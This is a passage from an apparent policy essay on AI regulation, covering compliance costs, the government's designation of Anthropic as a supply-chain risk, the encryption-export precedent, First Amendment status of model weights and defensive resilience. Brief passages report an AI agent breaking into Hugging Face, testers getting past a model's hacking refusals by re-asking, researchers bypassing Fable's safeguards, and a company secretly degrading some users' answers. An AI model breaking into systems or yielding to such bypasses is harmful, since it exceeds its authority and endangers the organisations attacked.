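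Even without lobbying, officials may also favour companies because they depend on them for information. Howard cites Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who imagines the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that financial products are too complicated for lawmakers and that banks should set their own rules. Howard proposes building up expertise inside government. A competent licensing authority would need the same expertise, so this objection is partly an argument for spending more on regulators.

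### What compliance costs

Some of the cost of following a rule is the same for every company. Suppose safety tests, lawyers and reports cost every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 50% for a company with $10 million. The smaller company will probably give up or sell itself to the larger one, even if nobody intended the rule to have that effect.

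Legislators can avoid most of the problem by exempting small companies. Illinois, for example, draws a line at $500 million in annual revenue.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue without an exemption | Share with a $500 million exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $100 million | 5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

With the exemption, a $5 million cost can never exceed about 1% of a company's revenue, and small developers gain a slight advantage over large ones. Since startups don't pay the cost, anyone who objects that such a law would crush them has to explain how.

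Under the exemption, a company with $499 million in revenue would lose money by selling another $2 million worth of services, because it would then owe $5 million in compliance costs. This matters little at that size, and legislators could phase the duties in. A bigger problem is that revenue doesn't measure danger. A laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything, so a revenue threshold may exempt the kind of company a safety law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover such a company.

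Exemptions for small companies also do less to fix a licensing law than a reporting law, because waiting for permission is expensive too. A startup with $24 million that spends $2 million a month would use up half its money during a six-month wait for approval, while a large competitor could keep selling last year's model. Models improve quickly, so the startup's may also be out of date by the time officials approve it. Legislators could exempt small companies from licensing as well, but the law would then offer no protection against a dangerous model from a small developer.

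### Surveillance

Howard's first fear about state control is enforcement. He cites Yo Shavit, who studied how governments might use features in chips to check compliance with rules on AI training. Shavit wrote that enforcing such rules exhaustively would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", and called this ethically unacceptable. Howard agrees, but thinks less exhaustive enforcement would fail.

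Shavit, like Sastry and colleagues, would instead monitor specialised chips in data centres and leave personal computers alone. Howard's objection therefore applies only to a government that also wants to stop every small training run.

AI also threatens privacy in a way that doesn't depend on how governments regulate it. Ball explained to the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that the American government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone but can often buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it. The law doesn't treat this analysis as surveillance. Before AI, the cost of paying analysts protected most people from being studied this way.

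AI can remove that protection by making surveillance cheaper, without any change in the law. Suppose an analyst costs $150,000 a year and can follow 20 people, or $7,500 per person. A budget of $75 million then covers 10,000 people. If AI agents can do the work for $50 per person, the same budget covers 1.5 million. These figures are invented, but they show why deciding who controls AI includes deciding what the government may do with it. In early 2026, one company tried to limit what the government may do.

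### The designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed many uses that its ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see how the military was using the model.

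In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws.

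Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military was running it, and conceded that the model was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. It still claimed that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said to the press. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger.

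On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the outcome depended heavily on the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, and that its motives didn't matter. It also found that the government had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public advocacy, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's reading of the same events.

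Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate as a supply-chain risk any contractor that enforces contract terms the government dislikes, even lawful terms applied in good faith. The National Law Review's article gives the everyday example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. By the majority's reasoning, that ability might make the company a supply-chain risk.

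The California court permanently blocked one designation, but the other remains in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). Federal contractors must still keep Anthropic's products out of the work that designation covers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

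This episode is the best evidence for critics' fear of state power. The government used a law about supply chains against Anthropic, an American company that wanted to limit surveillance. With a licensing law, it could have threatened the company's right to train models. It could also have made dropping the two restrictions a condition of the licence, and a system meant to make AI safer would then have made it less safe. Many opponents of AI regulation saw this danger. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the Cato Institute, several technology trade associations and Ball.

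The dispute is weaker evidence that avoiding AI regulation limits state power. The government acted without a licensing law, and refusing to pass one would leave its procurement powers and the Defense Production Act unchanged. The two rulings also suggest that drafting matters a great deal, since a law limited to adversaries protected Anthropic much better than one covering any person who might manipulate a product. If legislators create a licence, the critics' argument is a strong reason to define the grounds for refusal narrowly and to require a hearing before officials act.

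### Private power

The Pentagon had a legitimate complaint, despite its conduct. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026), writing for the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Many people who dislike how Hegseth behaved would also dislike an army that needed a company's approval for its operations. But the department could have bought from another supplier, as Lin pointed out, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

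Konwinski objects both to Anthropic's decision to secretly worsen some users' answers and to its assumption that the decision was its to make. In his view, nobody elected the company, and its good intentions don't make it accountable. This is a problem for anyone who opposes regulation on the grounds that it concentrates power, because a few unregulated companies already decide who may use the best models and for what.

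Mounk doubts that there is a good answer to who should control AI. He doesn't want the government to control a technology that would let it watch everybody, and he doesn't want private individuals to control one that could threaten nuclear weapons systems. He adds that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison, because a president can't use them to manipulate public opinion at home. Ball prefers private ownership with light regulation. He asks people to imagine that the government owned every bank and could see and block all their spending, and thinks government ownership of AI would threaten liberty in a similar way. That is a good argument against nationalising AI companies, but it hardly applies to a law that requires them to report dangerous capabilities.

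Konwinski instead proposes creating a competitor to the companies, a research commons funded with public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a private laboratory. It would reduce the companies' power without giving officials a veto over anyone's research. But he admits even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, so it would probably not have the most powerful models.

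### Who gains

Howard noted that many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by those companies' investors. The critics have interests too. Nvidia gains from open models and loses customers because of export controls. Andreessen's firm invests in startups that would have to pay for licences or compete with licence holders. Closed laboratories would gain if the government restricted free alternatives to their products, although they would also bear most of the cost of strict safety rules.

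These interests now fund election campaigns. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who prefer a single, light national framework to stricter state laws. Meta set up its own committee. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards.

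Critics of licensing usually apply Stigler's theory by arguing that big companies want regulation to protect them from competition. If that were so, the companies should be paying for more regulation, but on these early figures, far more of the industry's money went to the side that wanted less. The theory still fits some of this spending, because companies can capture a government by preventing rules as well as by writing them. Anthropic is closer to the bootlegger in Andreessen's story, since it asks for safety rules and for tighter limits on the chips its Chinese competitors need. But it opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, a ban that would have removed some of its cheapest competition.

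## The encryption precedent and the free-speech objection

People who doubt that governments can hold back AI often point to the US attempt to hold back encryption in the 1990s. The government restricted the export of programs that scramble messages, then lifted most of those restrictions in January 2000. The dispute also produced the legal argument that code is speech, which opponents of AI licensing now apply to model weights.

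### From PGP to the rules of 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program for home computers. Friends uploaded it to American networks, and people abroad soon had copies. US export law treated strong encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence. In 1993 federal investigators began a criminal inquiry into whether Zimmermann had broken that law. They dropped it in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people all over the world were using PGP.

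The government also tried to supply its own encryption. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, meant for telephones. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. During a call, each chip sent a block of data that police could use to find the key, and the other chip would not work unless this block passed a 16-bit check. Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed in 1994 that the check was too short. With only 65,536 possible values, a user could try random blocks until a false one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average on the device he tested. The user then had strong encryption that the police couldn't open. In any case, few people wanted to buy a telephone to which the government held a key, and the scheme failed within a few years.

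Exporters meanwhile faced a limit on key length. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an eavesdropper who tries every key. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find the key to a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser. The search took eight days. A 128-bit key, the length Netscape offered to Americans, has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

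The government raised the export limit too slowly to keep up with code-breaking. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government announced that companies could export 56-bit encryption widely. The rules of January 2000 let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after one technical review. They also let anyone post encryption source code online as long as they notified the government. Some controls remained, mainly on exports to embargoed countries and sales to foreign governments.

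### What defeated the controls

The export controls were ineffective because other countries developed strong encryption themselves. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. PGP had used a Swiss cipher since 1992, and in October 2000 the US government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard.

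Banks and online shops needed encryption, and American software companies complained that the controls were costing them sales to foreign competitors. In 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives co-sponsored a bill that would have removed most of the restrictions.

The courts added pressure, but no final judgment forced the government to relax its rules. The White House announced the change in September 1999, four months after the government lost the most important case and while its request for a rehearing was pending. The loss may well have affected the timing, but the government would probably have relaxed the rules within a year or two anyway, given what Congress and the software industry were already demanding.

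While they lasted, the controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption by several years, which gave intelligence agencies more time to read other people's messages. They also did unintended damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak encryption left over from the export rules, fifteen years after companies had stopped needing it. Critics of AI controls could make more use of this episode, because a restriction aimed at foreigners harmed ordinary users at home long after its repeal.

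### *Bernstein* and *Junger*

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He based his case on free speech partly because he had little choice. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that courts almost never reviewed export decisions unless someone claimed a constitutional right.

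On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained its publication. Judge Bright joined the majority but had doubts. His short opinion, reproduced in IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, accepts the dissenting judge's point that code also controls computers and suggests that the Supreme Court might review the case.

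The U.S. Department of Justice asked for a new hearing in June in its *Petition for Panel Hearing and Rehearing En Banc* (1999). A majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges agreed, and the court's September 30 order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), sent the case to a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion. The larger panel never decided the case because the government changed its rules first. A district judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

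Bernstein therefore won a famous opinion that is not a precedent in the Ninth Circuit or anywhere else. People who date the victory to 1996 are thinking of an earlier ruling by a district judge, which binds no other court. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who favour licensing dangerous models, get some of the history wrong in their long and careful study of the legal obstacles, *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They correctly call *Bernstein* non-binding, but they write that the government withdrew the case, when the court withdrew its own opinion. They also write that the court denied protection to object code, the string of ones and zeros that a machine executes, but the panel had left that question open.

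The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the surviving precedent, and it binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department said four of his programs needed an export licence. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but an electronic copy of the book would have needed a licence if it contained controlled software.

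The court held on April 4, 2000, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. But because code also makes computers do things, the court said a government may restrict it for an important reason such as national security, if it shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction will reduce them. The judges didn't decide whether the encryption rules met this test, and sent the case back so that a lower court could consider the new rules.

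The Sixth Circuit said that code is speech, but in the same opinion it said that the government may sometimes regulate it. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a 2026 blog post on AI policy, makes the same reply to people who use the slogan "code is speech" today, pointing out that governments already regulate a lot of speech.

### How far the comparison goes

Anyone who has the files for PGP or Kimi K3 can copy them, but one person could write PGP, and its source code was short enough to print. MIT Press published it as a book in 1995 because the export rules didn't cover printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed newer version and turned it back into software. K3 would fill about 520 million pages, at 3,000 characters a page and one character per byte. It also needs a rack of data-centre chips to run, whereas PGP could run on a home computer.

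The critics' best comparison between encryption and AI is foreign supply, because a ban on publishing American model weights would leave everyone else with a close Chinese substitute. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese laboratories still want American chips, whereas foreign cryptographers needed only published mathematics and an ordinary computer.

Encryption also favours the defender to an unusual degree. Adding a bit to the key doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user. No one has found a comparable rule for AI and hacking. The same model can find a flaw for someone who will repair it or someone who will exploit it. Encryption helped criminals hide, but police still had informants and search warrants, and no encryption program ever broke into a company by itself, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Open models can help defenders too, and Hugging Face's own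 team relied on one to investigate the attack. Still, these differences make the good outcome after 2000 weak evidence that releasing powerful AI would turn out as well.

Clipper is a closer precedent than PGP for proposals, such as Gomes's, to build safeguards into AI chips. Clipper's designers kept the cipher secret, but one outside researcher, Blaze, still found a way around the system a little over a year after the announcement. A treaty that depended on trustworthy chips would need many researchers like him to attack the design before manufacturers sold millions of the chips.

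### Whether weights are speech

Many people who want constitutional protection for AI start with what models write. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. He relies for the second point on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about how social media companies arrange what users see.

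*LLMs and SCOTUS*, a post on the blog Bet On It, goes much further, arguing that if a language model's output is speech, almost all regulation of AI is illegal. It predicts that the Supreme Court will side with the government anyway. A reader replied that most proposed rules concern conduct, such as safety testing and data handling, and that conduct isn't immune from regulation just because it eventually leads to speech. The reader is right, since a rule barring laboratories from giving hacking agents internet access during tests wouldn't stop anyone from expressing an opinion.

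Weights are harder to classify than outputs or training methods. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that weights should not receive First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher agree about weights but expect courts to protect training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. Under that approach, the government could perhaps stop an American developer from publishing a model, but would find it much harder to stop the developer from publishing a paper on how to build one.

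Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, arguing that its design may be expressive in places but that the First Amendment doesn't protect the elevator shafts and foundations. The comparison helps them less than they suppose, because a city can forbid an unsafe building but would have trouble forbidding someone to publish the drawings. The argument works if weights are like the building, but if they are like very detailed drawings, it supports rules on running a model more than rules on publishing it. Their comparison with object code is better, since nobody reads trillions of parameters to learn what the developer thinks, but they can't rely on *Bernstein* to support it.

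On the other side, the Abundance Institute told the Commerce Department in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that courts should apply their most demanding test to rules aimed at language models. A retitled revision of Mark and Scher's paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, says only that the First Amendment may provide some protection for algorithms, whereas the original described that protection as likely.

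The government's reason for banning Chinese models would also matter. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. Banning a Chinese model because of the views it expresses about Taiwan would invite comparison with that case, while banning it because it writes insecure code would be easier to defend.

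### What a licence would have to satisfy

How much the government must prove depends on what kind of restriction a court thinks it is looking at.

| How a court sees the rule | What the government must show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction on speech | A rational reason | Security rules for a data centre |
| A restriction that ignores what the speech says | An important interest and a rule that substantially serves it | A permit that depends on a model's ability to break into computers |
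| A restriction on particular content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule | A duty to stop a model from explaining how to make a bioweapon |
| An order against publication | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage | An injunction against a research paper |

Mark and Scher expect a licensing law to contain both kinds of speech restriction in the middle of the table. Lawyers call the milder test intermediate scrutiny and the stricter one strict scrutiny. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, but Mark and Scher think a rule against help with biological weapons could. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, even without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. The case shows that courts sometimes accept predictions about security. But it concerned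 help given directly to known terrorist groups, and the Court distinguished this from independent speech. Someone who publishes a model's weights usually isn't working with a terrorist group, so the case supports a licence less strongly than Mark and Scher suggest.

The milder test would also be difficult for the government. Under *Junger*, a restriction must actually reduce the harm, so a court might have to decide from evidence whether AI can be contained. A developer could argue that blocking its release is pointless because comparable Chinese models exist, and the government would have to show that defenders were using the few months gained. The government would also have to connect the harm to the publication of model weights. In 2025, Mark and Scher thought nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. The break-in at Hugging Face has since caused real harm, but it was mostly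 the work of a model with unpublished weights.

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before it happens. The phrase about direct, immediate and irreparable damage comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The best-known exception is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a district judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the judge's order. The case is useful to opponents of AI control because the restraint was legally doubtful and also failed to keep the information from being published.

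A licence differs from such an order because it lets people publish once they have met the conditions. Mark and Scher think courts would accept a licensing rule that sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, allows appeal to a judge and makes the government justify any refusal. These requirements come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A licensing rule that applies regardless of the content of speech needs fewer of these safeguards, but its standards must still be clear enough for a court to review.

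Promptness could be the hardest requirement for an AI regulator to meet. In a 1971 case about obscene photographs, the Supreme Court read deadlines into the customs law. The government had to go to court within 14 days of seizing the material, and the court had to finish the case within 60 days. A judge might allow more time for AI, but a licensing authority that took six months to test each model would run a serious legal risk if weights counted as speech.

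In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime either way. This is sensible even for someone who thinks weights are obviously not speech. The protections would give the law a better chance of surviving if a court disagreed, and they would protect developers from an official who dislikes them even if no court ever did. Deadlines for licensing decisions would also shorten the wait for startups.

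On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed controls without those protections when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. The letter followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. A later analysis in Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If the models' answers count as speech, that selectiveness would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny, because leaving most of the danger unregulated suggests that the rule has some other purpose.

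### Emergency powers and informational materials

A president who wanted to ban foreign AI without waiting for Congress would probably turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This 1977 statute lets the president block transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Since 1988, an exception known as the Berman Amendment has barred the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, either directly or indirectly. Congress broadened the exception in 1994 to cover every format and medium, but the exception doesn't protect some items that other export laws control.

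Courts relied on the exception to block the first attempt to ban TikTok. In 2020 the Trump administration used IEEPA to order the app's removal from American app stores starting September 27, and to stop American companies from providing hosting and other technical services to it starting November 12. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the download ban just before it took effect. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the remaining restrictions in October, in a case brought by three people who made videos for the app, and Nichols also blocked them in December. Both judges thought the government had probably exceeded its powers, because restricting the app indirectly restricted the videos on it. President Biden revoked the order in June 2021, before an appeals court had decided the question.

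These rulings could complicate a ban on hosting Chinese models. The administration tried to stop American companies from hosting TikTok, and the judges treated this as an indirect restriction on what users posted. An American host could make the same argument about the text that Kimi K3 generates, or claim that the weights themselves are informational materials. The host might lose, because TikTok carried videos people had made for others to watch, whereas K3 generates text only when a customer asks for it. Weights also look more like a tool than a film. But the government couldn't assume that sanctions on Moonshot would easily end American hosting of K3.

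The exception limits only what a president can do alone under IEEPA. Congress passed a law against Chinese ownership of TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. The government could defend a statute against Chinese models in a similar way if Congress had evidence of a comparable danger.

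Commerce avoided the exception in June 2026 by relying on a different statute, which governs exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this statute lacks IEEPA's limit, although its regulations exempt software that is already widely available. More fundamentally, the essay questions the order's treatment of access to Fable as an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but a person who sends Fable a question receives only an answer and never sees the weights. The regulations even exclude object code from this kind of export, though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source. If weights resemble object code, as Mark and Scher argue, they are harder to defend as speech, but the government also has a harder time treating access to them as an export.

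Legion, an American legal software company, sued over the order on June 23. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the company's developers in Canada had lost access to their tools. Legion argues in its complaint, among other things, that Fable counts as informational material. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said the government could do the same to OpenAI or any other company, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic's customers were using Fable again by July, when Hugging Face tried it during its investigation.

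### The right to compute

Some opponents of regulation want more protection than the First Amendment gives them. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, protects "computational resources", including hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. It requires any restriction on privately owning or using them for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard is essentially strict scrutiny, and it applies whether or not the computing involves speech.

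If Montana required a licence for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, it could answer a First Amendment challenge by arguing that training isn't speech and that the state therefore needs only a rational reason for the rule. But the act would require the state to show that the danger was of the highest order and that nothing milder, such as a duty to report the run, would deal with it. This would be hard to prove for a harm that is only predicted, and the law may be intended to make such rules hard to defend.

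The act still allows regulation. It counts preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes among the compelling interests, and it requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. Its protection for "lawful purposes" also leaves a gap that the drafters could have avoided. If the legislature made unlicensed training a crime, the state could argue that the purpose was no longer lawful, though a judge would probably resist a reading that made the act meaningless.

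The idea has spread beyond Montana. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted its own version, and legislators in Ohio and New Hampshire introduced proposals. New Hampshire's was a constitutional amendment, which would be much stronger than Montana's statute because a later legislature can repeal or override a statute by passing another law. Montana's act therefore mostly restrains state agencies and local governments. Neither a state statute nor a state constitution could block a valid federal licensing law, because federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law.

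## Strengthening defences instead of restricting models

Most opponents of licensing accept that some people will misuse AI. They would rather protect the things an attacker might target than control who has a model. Strong defences make a hospital network safer whether the attacker uses a stolen American model, a downloaded Chinese one or no AI at all.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early academic version of this idea. It argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones. It therefore proposes complementing restrictions with measures that reduce the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, had also led the 2023 white paper on licensing that Howard attacked.

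### Thompson against Kapoor and Narayanan

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson considered Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the car. He agreed that the economy looked normal so far. Unemployment was under 5%, and employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he took seriously the possibility that AI systems, unlike cars or power stations, will soon build better versions of themselves. New dangers could then arrive quickly and in many fields at once. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he also thinks that AI's abilities can surprise its developers, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules on what companies may release.

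Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, which gives three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it is precautionary, it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 had all three, since it cut off ordinary customers over what hackers might do, without a vote in Congress. A statute requiring safety tests would go through normal lawmaking and could keep the burden on customers small.

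Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, access to the model. Supporters of nonproliferation would dispute that there is only one. A 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. But all three measures fail together if a developer outside the system publishes a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a breakthrough in cheap training could end the policy suddenly, and that the damage would be worse if the government had neglected other defences in the meantime. Resilience, by contrast, tends to fail one piece at a time, so if one hospital forgets to update its computers, another may still be safe.

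They challenge supporters of restrictions to say where those would stop, for example at open weights, at approval of every new model, or at limits on researchers' travel. As a warning, they cite a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Its first draft would have criminalised posting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The example also helps the other side, because ordinary lawmaking narrowed a sweeping restriction.

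### Whether bug-finding tools are a good precedent

Much of the dispute is about the offence-defence balance, or whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software. Early internet worms did billions of dollars' worth of damage. Companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, and getting better at sending out updates, and governments didn't restrict computers.

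Defenders also benefited from flaw-finding tools that attackers could download for free. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something crashes. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would lead the program down each possible path. Kapoor and Narayanan call these tools "superhuman" because no person could search for flaws on that scale. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that fifteen-year-olds brought down leading online shops and search engines in the internet's early years, and they think government action might plausibly have reduced the harm.

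The precedent applies only partly to AI agents. A company that scans its own code with an agent still sees more than an outsider does. But when a fuzzer produces a crash, a skilled person has to work out whether it is useful and write the attack, which kept many people from doing harm with a free tool. An agent can do much of this work itself at low cost. When AISI tested models on its simulated company network, a run with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's shorter hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking a few more times.

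Criminals don't seem to have taken much advantage yet. The security company Rapid7 found AI playing a working part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). In the documented cases, people still chose the targets. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek says AI-driven discovery of flaws really has exploded, but a matching rise in attacks "hasn't materialized". These findings support Kapoor and Narayanan, but they cover only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and they come from a period when the models with the strongest proven hacking abilities were closed. Even Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which defends open models, treats an open version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a harder case than the more hypothetical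 risks behind earlier alarms.

### Whether biology is different

For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. They reason that an attacker needs more than information. He also needs materials, equipment, and practical skill that is hard to learn from text, and each of these gives defenders a chance to stop him.

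Amodei doubts that this will be enough. In Anthropic's July statement he worries that capable models may let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Vaccinating a country takes far longer than patching software, which a company can do on millions of machines overnight. If he is right that the materials are widely available, screening orders would also catch less than Kapoor and Narayanan hope.

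But vaccines are among the slowest defences. A government can stockpile masks and expand disease monitoring before it knows which virus is coming. Amodei's argument is therefore strong against plans to respond once an attack has begun, but weaker against starting to prepare now.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps amateurs in a laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from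 its genetic sequence.

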